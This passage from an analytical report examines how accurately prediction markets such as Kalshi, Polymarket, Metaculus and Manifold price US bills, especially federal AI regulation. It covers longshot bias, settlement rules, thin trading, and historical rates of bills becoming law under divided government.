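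The political category is also very broad. It includes Electoral College results, governors' races and the New York mayoralty. Contracts about the Trump administration are probably the closest to legislation, and their slope ranged from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left. A slope of 0.54 would raise a 13-cent price to a 26% probability instead of lowering it.

Leaving out the intercept adds another error. Intercepts in politics average close to zero, but they are as large as 0.5 in some groups of trades. An intercept that large would move the 3.6% to 2% or 6%, depending on its sign. Le's full formula includes the intercept, and anyone correcting a real price should use the figures for the matching group. Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the formula hasn't been fitted to a bill priced at 2 cents.

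These slopes are less precise than the number of trades suggests, because a contract has only one outcome even if thousands of people trade it. Le's Kalshi politics data cover about 850 events. After allowing for this, Le found that roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups was noise. Le still found political compression after that adjustment, but the size of any one slope is much less certain.

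Other researchers used different methods and also found that cheap contracts cost too much. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, collected prices from Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025, none of them from more than ten days before a market closed. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees. For yes contracts in politics, their fitted line is

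$$\text{frequency (in \%)} = \text{price} - 1.9 + 0.022 \times \text{price}$$

with the price in cents. At 13 cents it gives 11.4%, the same as Le's Polymarket slope. The last term is too small to distinguish from zero, so in this sample political yes contracts were about 2 cents too expensive at nearly every price. That is a tilt towards yes more than a squeeze towards 50%. For a bill the two errors have the same effect, since "yes" means that it becomes law and the price is usually low.

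*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) found that Polymarket buyers of political contracts priced below 10 cents lost 16% on average when each market counted equally and 46% when each dollar did. If the average price was 6 cents, those losses imply true chances of about 5% and 3%. Across all subjects, however, the average loss became a 4% gain when each event had equal weight, regardless of how many contracts it contained. Events with many contracts had worse returns, and a list of a dozen bills under one heading is such an event.

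These results matter for conditional forecasts because a joint contract on a flip and a new law is nearly always a long shot. At the earlier prices of 6 cents for the joint contract and 79 cents for the flip, P(bill | flip) appears to be 7.6%. If the joint event's true chance is 4% and the flip is priced correctly, P(bill | flip) is 5%.

### Why long shots stay too expensive

If a contract's price is too high, traders can profit by selling it, which on these exchanges means buying "no". Several things make that trade unattractive when the event is unlikely and months away.

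One is that the money stays locked up until the contract settles. For months, Polymarket's contract against the return of Jesus Christ in 2025 traded at around 96 cents. Few buyers can have thought there was a 4% chance of the Second Coming. They wanted a return on money that they couldn't use for most of the year, as Gebele and Matthes (2026) explain in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*. Their model multiplies the probability by a discount for the wait:

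$$\text{price} = \text{probability} \times D(\text{time to settlement})$$

If a bill has a true 4% chance of becoming law by the end of a Congress that has two years to run, a no contract is worth 96 cents on average. A trader who wants 5% a year will pay at most $0.96 / 1.05², or about 87 cents. Since a yes and a no together pay $1, she won't bet against the bill until the yes contract reaches about 13 cents. Tying up money for two years can therefore produce a gap as large as the one in Le's Kalshi data.

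Gebele and Matthes estimated the discount from contracts that were almost certain to pay, then corrected other high prices for it. The correction removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency for prices to be less accurate when contracts are further from settling. The lower figure is safer because some of the contracts they treated as certain carried real risk, which made the estimated discount too large.

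Paying interest on locked money should reduce the problem. If an exchange paid 4% a year, the trader in the example would need only 1% more, and the bill's yes price couldn't stay much above 6 cents. Kalshi pays interest on collateral, and Gebele and Matthes found that its near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 than Polymarket's. In a simulation in Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), interest removed about 83% of the effect of a long wait on accuracy, mostly by drawing in more traders.

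But Le's results don't fit this explanation neatly. More than a month before resolution, compression was much worse on Kalshi than on Polymarket, which historically paid little or no interest. Kalshi may not have paid interest for the whole period Le studied, which starts in 2021, but locked-up money is unlikely to be the only cause.

Fees are a smaller obstacle. Kalshi's standard trading fee is 7 cents × *p* × (1 − *p*) per contract, or about 0.8 cents for a contract priced at 13 cents. A trader who gives the bill an 11% chance expects to gain 2 cents by selling, and the fee takes 40% of that. Abolishing fees would not remove the bias, because bets on long shots also lost money in Polymarket markets without fees, according to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe.

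The reward is also small compared with the risk. Bürgi and colleagues calculate that traders who posted offers for Kalshi contracts at 50 cents or more, and waited for someone to accept, earned 2.6% on average. The standard deviation of the return on one contract was 33%. A trader can spread that risk over hundreds of contracts only if hundreds have enough money in them, and most have little. Few people knew about the bias until recently. Bürgi and colleagues found some sign that it weakened in 2025, and they expect that publicity could shrink it further.

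People may buy long shots because they overestimate small chances. In the model that best fits the Kalshi data, traders' average belief lies about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%. If a bill's true chance were 4%, they would on average put it at about 8%. Bürgi and colleagues could not reproduce the losses without some error of this kind. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on yes in markets that mostly settle as no. Such markets include nearly all those on whether a bill becomes law.

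### The thin record on bills themselves

Le, Bürgi and colleagues, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe all report results for politics as a whole, and none publishes a separate score for bills. Their papers therefore can't show how well traders priced the 2010 health reform, the 2017 attempt to repeal it, a government shutdown or the crypto laws. The reliability of market prices on bills has to be inferred from other political contracts.

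Existing markets on bills show why a score would be hard to interpret. Accrue's *Which bills will become law in 2026?* lists 14 contracts, each of which settles as yes if its measure becomes law by 31 December. At one point during the year, the nine that have little to do with AI stood as follows.

| Contract | Price in cents | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| Housing for the 21st Century Act | 58.5 | $30,000 |
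| Renewal of Section 702 surveillance powers | 58 | $70,000 |
| Critical-minerals stockpile | 51 | $1 |
| Film and TV production expensing | 45 | $50 |
| Trump Airport | 37.9 | $184 |
| $2.50 coin | 36 | $202 |
| SHOWER Act | 33 | $206 |
| Credit-card routing competition | 24.5 | $27 |
| Smithsonian Women's History Museum | 6.5 | $3,000 |

Two contracts accounted for nearly all the money. Six of the others had attracted $670 combined, and one AI-related contract was priced at 55 cents although nobody had traded it. The credit-card contract had recently fallen by 27.5 cents, though people had traded only $27 of it in total. A price in a market that small is better read as the result of the last small order than as a forecast.

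The six barely traded contracts had an average price of 38 cents. Taken literally, this means that about two of the six should become law within the year. Congress enacts only a few per cent of the bills that members introduce, and although the bills on this list are likelier to pass than most, 38% looks high. A trader who was sure that the SHOWER Act would fail could have bought "No" contracts at 67 cents. But the market held only $95 of open orders, so she would have made less than $50 and had to wait until the end of the year for it, which is too little to attract many people who know Congress well.

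The two large contracts deserve more weight, but $70,000 is less than a third of what traders put into Kalshi's House district contracts in 2024, and those contracts' prices were less accurate than FiveThirtyEight's model.

A score for the nine contracts would also depend on one or two votes. If only the surveillance renewal becomes law, the prices in the table would have a Brier score of 0.159, worse than the 0.111 for a forecast that gave every bill a 0% chance. If the housing bill also becomes law, the prices would score 0.140 and the 0% forecast would score 0.222. One more law reverses the ranking, so a single year's list can't show whether traders know anything about Congress.

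A useful record would need hundreds of settled contracts, including those on bills that failed, and a rule for choosing which price to score. Prices from one week or one month before the outcome are misleading for bills, because the scorer has used the ending to choose the date. If a bill passes, the outcome comes on the day the president signs it, and both chambers have often voted by the week before. If it fails, the outcome comes at the deadline, and by the last week everyone can see that no time is left. In both cases the prices would look very accurate. Prices from fixed dates, such as the first day of every month, avoid this problem and match what a strategist would have seen. The same objection applies in part to Le's grouping of trades by time to closing, because if an exchange closes a contract when the bill is signed, nobody trading it could have known how long it had left.

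### Why bills are harder to forecast than elections

Unlike an election, a bill has no fixed date on which it is decided, and most bills never become law. A bill's probability of passing should therefore fall as time passes without news. If a bill has a 10% chance of becoming law over two years, spread evenly, and nothing has happened after the first year, about 5% remains. A market price that stays at 10 cents all year is then about twice as high as it should be.

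Government shutdowns are closer to elections in this respect. Funding runs out on a known date, and if Congress does nothing, the government shuts down and the contract resolves yes. Accurate prices on shutdowns would therefore be weak evidence that markets can accurately price contracts on whether a new regulatory law will pass.

Bills also have different voters from elections. Pollsters can sample an electorate of more than a hundred million people, and their errors are at least measurable. A bill depends on 535 members of Congress and the president, and usually on a handful of them. They know their own intentions, may conceal them, and can trade their votes for changes in the text. No poll of the public could have predicted the margin in July 2017, when the Senate rejected a narrow repeal of the health reform by 49 votes to 51 after three Republicans voted against it.

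Most bills that reach a final vote pass, because party leaders count votes in private and normally schedule a bill only when they expect to win. This makes the final stage look easier to forecast than the earlier ones. It is harder to predict whether the vote will take place. A bill's market price can stay low for months and then jump when leaders announce a date, so a market that is right in the last week may not have helped a strategist who had to decide months earlier.

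A bill may still become law after a failed vote. On 8 May 2025 the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to take up the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Eleven days later, after further negotiation, the same step passed with 66 votes, and Trump signed the law in July. The health reform of 2010 passed after a larger setback. In January that year Democrats lost the Senate seat that had given them a 60th vote, but the House then passed the version the Senate had already approved, and the president signed it in March. A forecaster who counts only the present votes will miss such changes in votes or procedure. But these recoveries are famous, and relying on them alone leads forecasters to overestimate the chances of bills that will not recover.

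### Insider trading rules and proposed bans

When leaders have counted the votes on a bill, they and their staff know much more than any outside trader. A ban on insider trading therefore excludes the people with the best information from a market on a bill, whereas in an election market it excludes few people who know the result.

In March 2026, the two large exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, tightened their rules on who can trade. Polymarket's new rules bar users from trading if they may hold confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome, which could include policymakers, according to Sweet (2026) in *Kalshi and Polymarket rush to update their policies*. Kalshi banned candidates from trading on their own campaigns and said it would block politicians in advance, as Axios reported in *New Senate bill would ban prediction markets on sports, politics and military*.

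Such rules can be hard to enforce. Sweet notes that some Polymarket users appeared to have profited from advance knowledge of US military action in Venezuela and Iran. In April, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these exchanges, announced an insider-trading case against a service member over contracts related to Nicolás Maduro, according to the law firm Katten. Polymarket accounts are pseudonymous, so a committee aide who traded there might never be caught.

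Sudden moves in the price of a bill are hard to interpret, because a jump of 20 cents might mean that an aide knows about a deal or that someone with no information spent $30. The amount traded helps to distinguish the two, so a strategist who sees such a jump should check it first. She can learn almost nothing from the move if hardly any money changed hands, but if a large sum did, it is worth calling the committee.

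Congress may also end these markets. In March, Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Jamie Raskin, both Democrats, proposed the STOP Corrupt Bets Act, which would ban contracts on elections, sports, government actions and military moves. Merkley told Axios that the problem included "a well-timed bet on Congress passing a bill". Two other bills from the same week would leave contracts on legislation in place. One, from Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and John Curtis, a Republican, would ban only contracts that resemble sports bets or casino games. The other, from Representatives Adrian Smith and Nikki Budzinski, also from different parties, would forbid senior officials from trading on inside information.

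Alfred (2026) reported in *Kalshi's Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* that by September even the restrictions the exchanges supported had stalled. Kalshi had more than two dozen federal lobbyists, including a former communications director for Merkley. All three bills will expire on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

Democrats won both chambers in November, so a new version of the Merkley–Raskin ban would have a better chance of a hearing in the next Congress. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The CFTC's chairman, whom Trump appointed, supports the exchanges, and Donald Trump Jr. has invested in Polymarket and advises Kalshi. A ban in the next two years therefore looks unlikely. If one passed, it could remove contracts on bills from American exchanges before they settled, and strategists relying on those prices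 would need another source of forecasts.

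## What forecasters have said about AI bills

Between March and July 2026, forecasters put the chance of new federal AI rules that year at anywhere from 9% to 32%. Thin trading explains part of the spread. The questions also have similar titles but would settle differently if the same law passed.

All of the 2026 questions expire by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, so none of them covers what Congress will do under Democratic control. The election could affect their outcomes only by changing what outgoing members were willing to pass in December.

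### The settlement rules

Kalshi's contract on whether "AI regulation" will become law covers much less than its title suggests. Under its terms, *AILEGISLATION*, a law counts only if it forbids the creation of products that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), limits how developers train them, prevents certain uses of them, or restricts trade in them across the US border. Under one sentence in the terms, "an introduced bill" on export controls would qualify, although the rest covers only bills that have become law. A careful trader would ask Kalshi about that before buying.

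The rules in Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* share the first three restrictions but apply them to AI systems in general. They leave out trade and add any law that requires human oversight of an AI system.

Metaculus asks about a statute or an executive order that puts a new safety requirement on companies developing or deploying AI. Duties such as risk assessments and incident reporting count if they depend on how capable the model is in general, but rules for one application, audience or type of content don't. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* reproduces these rules.

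The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND, asked whether the U.S. federal government would enact legislation in 2025 that substantively regulates AI. The answer would be yes only if Congress passed a law that names AI and creates a binding requirement, such as a transparency standard. Executive orders, research funding and study committees did not count.

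Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* resolves yes only if a federal law explicitly overrides state AI rules, even partly, or penalises states for having them. A federal law that displaced conflicting state laws without mentioning them would not count.

The table below gives the probabilities on the dates with available figures. Kalshi's figures come from *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing by the crypto wallet Solflare, and *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* on ClearMarket, a site that records both exchanges' prices. Quiver Quantitative reported the price of Kalshi's earlier contract. For the statute-or-order question, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* gives the platform's own figure, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the crowd's forecast a few weeks before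 the deadline.

| Question | Deadline | Probability of yes | Money or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AI regulation | 1 Jan 2027 | 32% in mid-March 2026; 17% on 3 June | $7,100 |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | 31 Dec 2026 | 28% on 14 May 2026; 9% on 3 June | $99,400 |
| Metaculus, statute or executive order | 31 Dec 2026 | 21% on 26 July 2026 | 820 forecasters |
| Manifold, copy of the Metaculus question | 31 Dec 2026 | 37% in early January 2026; 26% in May | 34 traders |
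| Manifold, preemption | 3 Jan 2027 | 38% in November 2025; 24% in March 2026 | 13 traders |
| Kalshi, AI regulation, earlier version | 31 Dec 2025 | 6% around 1 December 2025 | 93,600 contracts |
| RAND, substantive AI regulation | 31 Dec 2025 | 1% in July 2025; 1% on 5 December | – |

### The same laws under each rule

The five test cases below show how much the questions differ. Each answer applies a platform's written rules to the kind of measure described, assuming it took effect before the deadline.

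| Measure | Kalshi | Polymarket | Metaculus | RAND | Manifold, preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law like the TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| An executive order requiring safety tests of the most capable models | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A ban on exporting AI models | Yes, if aimed at AI specifically | Probably no | Only if tied to capability | Probably yes | No |
| A law that limits states and adds no duty for developers | No | No | No | No | Yes |
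| A reporting duty for frontier developers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it also preempts |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act would not resolve any of these questions as yes. The RAND Forecasting Initiative explains that the act deals with publishing AI-generated content and does not directly regulate AI systems. Kalshi evidently agreed, since its terms close the contract at 10 a.m. after a qualifying law, and the 2025 version was still trading more than six months after Trump signed the act.

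An executive order can settle only the Metaculus question, and only if it binds developers. The December 2025 order on state AI laws would not have counted even if Trump had signed it a month later, because it targeted the states. In an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, Scott Singer expected the order's most likely result to be a federal system for reporting AI incidents. If a president ordered developers of general-purpose models to report to such a system, the Metaculus question would resolve yes, but the questions on the two exchanges would not.

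The White House has told frontier developers to arrange audits, which raises a similar problem. The instruction came from a task force and is neither a statute nor an executive order. The answer to the Metaculus question could depend on whether an order made the audits compulsory, but a safety advocate cares much more about whether the audits happen.

Kalshi's trade clause covers AI software but excludes a blanket ban on exports to one country. The best-known export bills in Congress concern chips. Steptoe lists the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers first in line for advanced chips, and the RESTRICT Act, which would stop most sales of the best chips to countries of concern. Neither clearly restricts language-model products. Polymarket has a question on a law that would send chip exports to Congress for review, but Struct, a site that publishes Polymarket's trading records, shows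 only four traders and $41 in total.

The last row of the table matters most to anyone working on frontier AI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all take that approach, and CSIS says a possible federal bill is drawing on it. If Congress passed that bill, a trader who had bought "AI regulation" on Kalshi or "AI safety bill" on Polymarket would lose her money. Polymarket's market would be harder to settle if one of the stricter proposals passed, because Polymarket would have to decide whether giving a regulator the power to block models "forbids" the release of specific ones.

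Laws that few people would call AI safety bills could resolve Polymarket's question as yes. One bill on Steptoe's list, the SAFE Bet Act, would limit how sports-betting companies use AI to track wagers and target customers, which looks like a restriction on use. Another would require a doctor to review any AI-based refusal of prior authorisation by a Medicare Advantage plan, which looks like a human-oversight requirement. Neither had advanced past introduction by August.

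Singer notes that California's SB 53 has a mechanism for deferring to a federal standard. If a federal agency set up a reporting system that met California's conditions, part of the state law could give way without an act of Congress, and Manifold's preemption question would still resolve as no.

### Polymarket's 21-point fall

Polymarket opened its 2026 question on 12 November 2025. In the week to 25 April the price rose from about 17 cents to 27, according to *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, a listing on Orrery, which tracks the exchange. Nobody traded in the last 24 hours of that week. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, so one person can move the price by placing or cancelling an order.

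It moved much further in the following weeks. The figures come from Polymarket for 14 and 16 May, from Orrery's *The market moved* for 18 May, and from ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* for 3 June.

| Date in 2026 | Price in cents | Total traded since opening |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 28 | $98,173 |
| 16 May | 30 | $98,190 |
| 18 May | 23 | – |
| 3 June | 9 | $99,437 |

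People traded $17 over the two days when the price rose from 28 to 30 cents, and $151.51 on the day it fell from 30 to 23. Trading over the whole fall from 30 to 9 cents totaled $1,247.

If the bill's 30% chance was spread evenly over the rest of the year, the passing of time explains only about 2 of those 21 points. The trading records don't show what caused the other 19. A single trader could have caused the drop, either because she had a strong opinion or because she wanted her money back. Polymarket nevertheless described its trading volume on the page as drawing on a "deep pool of market participants".

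The $2.7 billion traded on the midterms is about 27,000 times the total for this question. On Polymarket alone, the two contracts on Senate control had drawn $98 million when Republicans were still the favourites.

The date on which a strategist checked this price mattered far more than any correction for compression. The price was 30% on 16 May and 9% on 3 June, and applying Le's long-range slope for Polymarket politics would change either figure by less than two points. If no qualifying bill becomes law by 31 December, the 16 May price will have a Brier score of 0.09 and the 3 June price about 0.008. A reviewer could therefore use the same market to show that traders were badly wrong about AI legislation or nearly right, depending on the date chosen.

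On 3 June Kalshi's contract cost 17 cents and Polymarket's cost 9. A trader could buy yes on Polymarket and no on Kalshi for 83 cents, paying 92 cents in all. She would collect $1 if no AI law passed or if a law qualified on both exchanges. She could collect $2 if Congress passed a human-oversight law, because it would count only on Polymarket. But a ban on exporting AI software would probably count only on Kalshi, and she would then collect nothing.

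The 8-cent gap between the two contracts probably arose because hardly anyone had compared them. Only $31 had been traded on Kalshi's contract in the previous day. The gap could also be the traders' estimate of how much likelier an export ban was than a human-oversight law.

### How wording changes the number

The clearest evidence on how wording affects these forecasts comes from Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, where the same group of about twenty traders estimated the chances of several kinds of law passing before 3 January 2027. At one point they gave restrictions on deepfakes of real people a 71% chance, and restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing power 26%. At another, the figures were 43% and 13%. The estimates changed a lot, but both times the traders thought a deepfake law about three times as likely as a limit on large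 models. A "chance of AI regulation" quoted from this market therefore depends on which kind of law is meant.

The wording in that market changed too. One answer concerned a system for sorting AI applications into risk categories. A trader pointed out that almost any AI law sorts applications into those it covers and those it doesn't, so nearly any law would have qualified. The market's creator had meant something like the European Union's AI Act, so the answer now requires at least two risk categories with different rules for each.

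People and software can also misread a clear rule. In May the Manifold copy of the Metaculus question rose by about 12 points to 31% after news that the White House was studying an order to vet AI models before release. An automated trader then used a Gemini model with web search to estimate the chance at 45%, up from its estimate of 12% seven weeks earlier, and bought yes. The news was relevant because a binding order would have qualified.

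The bot's other main reason was that a Senate committee had approved the GUARD Act, which Steptoe describes as requiring chatbots to verify users' ages and make disclosures. That bill regulates only one application of AI, so it could not have resolved the question as yes. The price later fell back to 26%. By 26 July the Metaculus forecast was 21%, and users had listed a "watered down EO" on its page as one factor lowering the odds.

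Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus offer only a small sample of general-interest questions and constantly game the criteria. Alexander argues that AI forecasters remove this problem because they now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions and because anyone can ask them a question. A strategist could write the question she cares about, using her own definition of a frontier AI law. She would still have to check that each piece of evidence is relevant to the rule, which the bot apparently didn't do.

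Forecasts also depend on a question's deadline and on which legal forms count. In mid-2025, Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) appeared alongside two related questions. Forecasters gave a 5% chance to a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, and a 35% chance to a law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The second question is the closest of all these to what strategists want to know, because it runs through the whole of the next Congress. But a president could meet its terms by executive order, so the 35% is not an estimate for a bill.

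### How the 2025 questions ended

Congress passed no law in 2025 that met any of these rules. RAND's crowd forecast finished at 1%, and the question settled as no. Polymarket's 2025 question, which had the same rules as its successor, also settled as no, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Kalshi's contract must have ended the same way, since Steptoe lists no AI law enacted after May 2025.

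RAND's forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001, and Kalshi's December price of 6% has a score of 0.0036. These low scores can't show who understands Congress, because they are based on one outcome that nearly everyone expected.

Still, the difference between RAND's 1% and Kalshi's 6% is informative, because RAND's probability should generally have been the higher one. RAND's rule was easier to satisfy in most respects. For example, a transparency standard would have counted for RAND but not for Kalshi. Traders' reluctance to lock up money can't explain Kalshi's price of 6 cents, since a trader who bought no at 94 cents around 1 December would have earned about 6% in a month after fees. Some traders may have feared that a restriction would slip into a must-pass bill at the end of the year. The more ordinary explanation is that traders overpriced a long shot, a pattern researchers have found across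 political contracts.

Trader counts make these markets look more informative than they are. Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* lists 499 traders on Polymarket's question. Of the last 25 trades it lists, 19 were purchases of yes at a tenth of a cent per share, and 17 of those cost ten cents or less in total. Such purchases raise the number of traders without adding information about Congress.

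In an earlier two-day workshop, Metaculus brought professional forecasters together with subject-matter experts to assess ways of reducing AI risk. The participants thought meaningful US policy action was unlikely before 2027, but more likely if an AI incident happened first. The forecast that action was unlikely looks right for statutes. The other forecast is conditional on an AI incident, which none of the markets' rules mention.

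### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

The Senate's vote in July 2025 to drop the moratorium on state AI laws should have been a better test, because the provision had already passed the House and had a real chance. The last forecasts look very accurate, at 3% on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), 0.1% on Metaculus and 1% on Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, with Brier scores of 0.0009, 0.000001 and 0.0001.

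Those scores are not evidence of foresight, because the forecasts almost certainly date from after the vote. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting platform, opened its question on 6 June, 25 days before the vote, but its 3% forecast had been unchanged for a month. Metaculus opened its question on 30 June, the day before the vote, and scheduled scoring for 4 July. Manifold's 1% appears beside a 1 July note that the creator had closed the market. To judge these crowds, an evaluator would need their forecasts from mid-June.

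After the Senate's version tied the ban to broadband funds in June, the crowds were forecasting different events. Good Judgment Open's rules had covered this change from the start, since they counted a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funding.

The Manifold market's creator had written a rule about a ten-year ban, so he had to decide whether a penalty would count as one. On 16 June he ruled that it would count only if it was so severe that no state would risk it. On 27 June he added that $500 million per state would be too little, that $40 billion might be enough, and that he would probably cancel the market if the result was ambiguous. For two weeks, traders were therefore betting partly on how he would define a de facto ban.

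A third market, Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, drew 61 traders and settled as no. One trader argued that passage would require the Senate to overrule its parliamentarian on the Byrd rule and in effect end the filibuster. Another thought winning over Democrats was the likelier route, though still improbable. Both correctly expected the provision to fail, but neither comment identified what defeated it.

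A handful of Republicans turned against the proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, objecting that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The Senate removed it during a 27-hour series of amendment votes, then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. One more Republican vote against the bill would have defeated it, so party leaders could not risk losing another senator over AI. A forecaster who looked only at which party held the House, the Senate and the presidency would have greatly overestimated the moratorium's chances.

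## What past Congresses show about party control and new laws

A few hundred dollars could move the market prices on AI bills, so a forecaster needs a starting figure that doesn't depend on them. The usual choice is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. It is hard to decide which events count as similar. About 2% of all bills become law, but party leaders get at least part of what they want on about half of their top priorities.

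### How many bills become law

Members of the 118th Congress (2023–2024) introduced 16,554 bills and joint resolutions, of which only 274 became law. The counts below are sums from the yearly tables in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The number of laws comes from the National Archives' *118th Congress*.

| Stage reached | Bills and joint resolutions | Share that became law |
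|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 16,554 | 1.7% |
| Approved by a committee in the chamber where it started | 1,404 | at most 20% |
| Passed by the chamber where it started | 962 | 28% |

The 20% is an upper limit because some laws skipped committee. For example, the Senate passed a bill to declassify intelligence on the origins of COVID-19 the same day its sponsor introduced it.

Floor votes eliminate very few bills. In 2015–16 the House considered 782 bills on the floor and passed 773, according to Quorum, a company that sells legislative data. The hard steps are getting a bill scheduled for a vote and then getting the other chamber to act on it.

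Even 28% is too high an estimate for a contested AI bill that has passed the House, because many laws face no opposition. The 34 laws from 2023 included one that ordered coins for the Marine Corps's 250th anniversary, two that named veterans' clinics, and one that made the federal duck stamp, a permit for hunters, fully electronic.

Congress also tends to pass most of its laws late in its two-year term. The 118th Congress produced 34 laws in its first year and 240 in its second, so a forecast for the end of 2027 should be far lower than one for January 2029. President Biden signed the last four on 4, 5 and 6 January 2025, after that Congress had expired. A contract with a 3 January deadline could therefore settle as no even though Congress passed the bill in time.

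Counting only bills that pass under their own number misses many successes. In 2025, 61 bills became law that way, or 196 including those that Congress folded into larger laws, according to The Fulcrum. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) calls these folded-in bills "hitchhikers" and finds that more Senate bills became law inside House laws than on their own. If the 2025 ratio of all successful bills to those passed under their own number had held in 2023–24, about 5% of bills would have become law in some form.

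Must-pass bills carry most of the provisions that become law this way. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than six decades, so a provision in the final text is almost certain to become law. It is less certain that negotiators will include a provision and keep it in until the final text.

The 1.7% is also low by past standards. Congress enacted 460 laws in 2007–08 and 443 in 2017–18, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. Members also introduce more bills now. The House received 6,634 bills in 2015–16 and passed 13.5% of them, according to Brookings' *Vital Statistics* (2017). In 2023–24 it received 10,786 and passed 6 or 7%.

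### Whether divided government blocks new laws

On 3 January the United States returns to divided government, in which the president's party does not control both chambers of Congress. *Divided We Govern* (1991), by David Mayhew, found that the average two-year Congress from 1946 to 1990 passed 12.8 important laws under unified control and 11.7 under divided control, a difference that could easily be chance. Political scientists had long assumed that divided government meant stalemate. Mayhew chose the 267 laws in his count from journalists' end-of-session reviews and later judgements by policy specialists.

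Smith (1992), in *Book Review*, accepted the list but objected that Mayhew had no baseline, so twelve laws might be most of a short agenda or a small part of a long one. Smith also argued that divided control changes what laws contain. Between 1947 and 1988, presidents vetoed 31.5 bills per Congress under divided control and 26.1 under unified control.

*Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* (Howell, Adler and colleagues, 2000) sorted all 17,663 laws of that period into four levels of importance. Divided control reduced the number of laws considered landmarks at the time by about 30%. It made no substantial difference to the level below and increased the number of trivial laws. But laws that only later specialists considered landmarks were more common under divided control, so the 30% drop depends on using judgements from the time. *Divided Government and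 Significant Legislation* (2017), which goes back to 1789, found about four more significant acts per Congress under unified control in the twentieth century.

Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, provided the baseline that Smith had asked for. She took every legislative issue the New York Times discussed in its unsigned editorials from 1947 to 2012, counted an issue as salient if it came up four or more times in one Congress, and checked whether Congress and the president acted on it. Under unified control, they left an average of 40% of salient issues unresolved. In 2011–12, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate and the presidency, they left 71% unresolved.

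Binder's statistical model attributes only part of that difference to party control. Brookings' *Going Nowhere* reports her estimates that, in 1951–96, divided control added 8 percentage points to deadlock and a wide policy gap between the House and Senate added 13. When the data are extended to 2012, the effect of divided control falls just short of statistical significance. One reason is that Republicans held the House, Senate and presidency in 2003–04 and still left 60% of salient issues unresolved. The policy gap is probably smaller when one party holds both chambers, as Democrats soon will.

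A crisis can matter more than party control. Eight of the 35 salient issues in 2001–02 came directly from the attacks of 11 September, and Congress acted on all eight but left nearly half of the others unresolved. A serious AI incident could break the historical pattern in the same way, and a base rate from ordinary years doesn't account for that.

*One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee, 2022) uses the majority party's own priorities as its baseline, which is closer to what a strategist wants to know. It covers 284 priorities from 1985 to 2020, taken from leaders' opening speeches and the low-numbered bills reserved for leaders, and follows each one for two years.

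| Outcome for the majority | Unified control | Divided control |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No new law | 43% | 51% |

The gap between 43% and 51% could be chance, but the other two differences are statistically significant. Under divided control, compromises mostly take the place of clear wins. Under unified control, filibusters accounted for only a third of the failures, and disagreements within the majority party accounted for the rest. Under divided control, the president, the other chamber or a filibuster stopped 57% of the failed items, and the majority's own divisions stopped the rest.

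Curry and Lee's earlier study, *Non-Party Government*, examined how majority parties succeeded. Of their 254 priorities from 1985 to 2016, majorities got most of what they wanted on 50. In only 10 of those 50 cases, most of the other party opposed the measure in both chambers and none of its top leaders supported it. Nine of the ten came under unified control, and the tenth was a set of budget rules that needed no presidential signature.

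When majorities do pass a priority, they often bargain. The Niskanen Center's *Unified or Divided Government* describes one such bargain, a bill that combines something each party wants. The original FRONTIER Act did this, but Trahan's revision dropped the preemption, so Democrats would need to offer Republicans something else.

### What happened after four earlier flips

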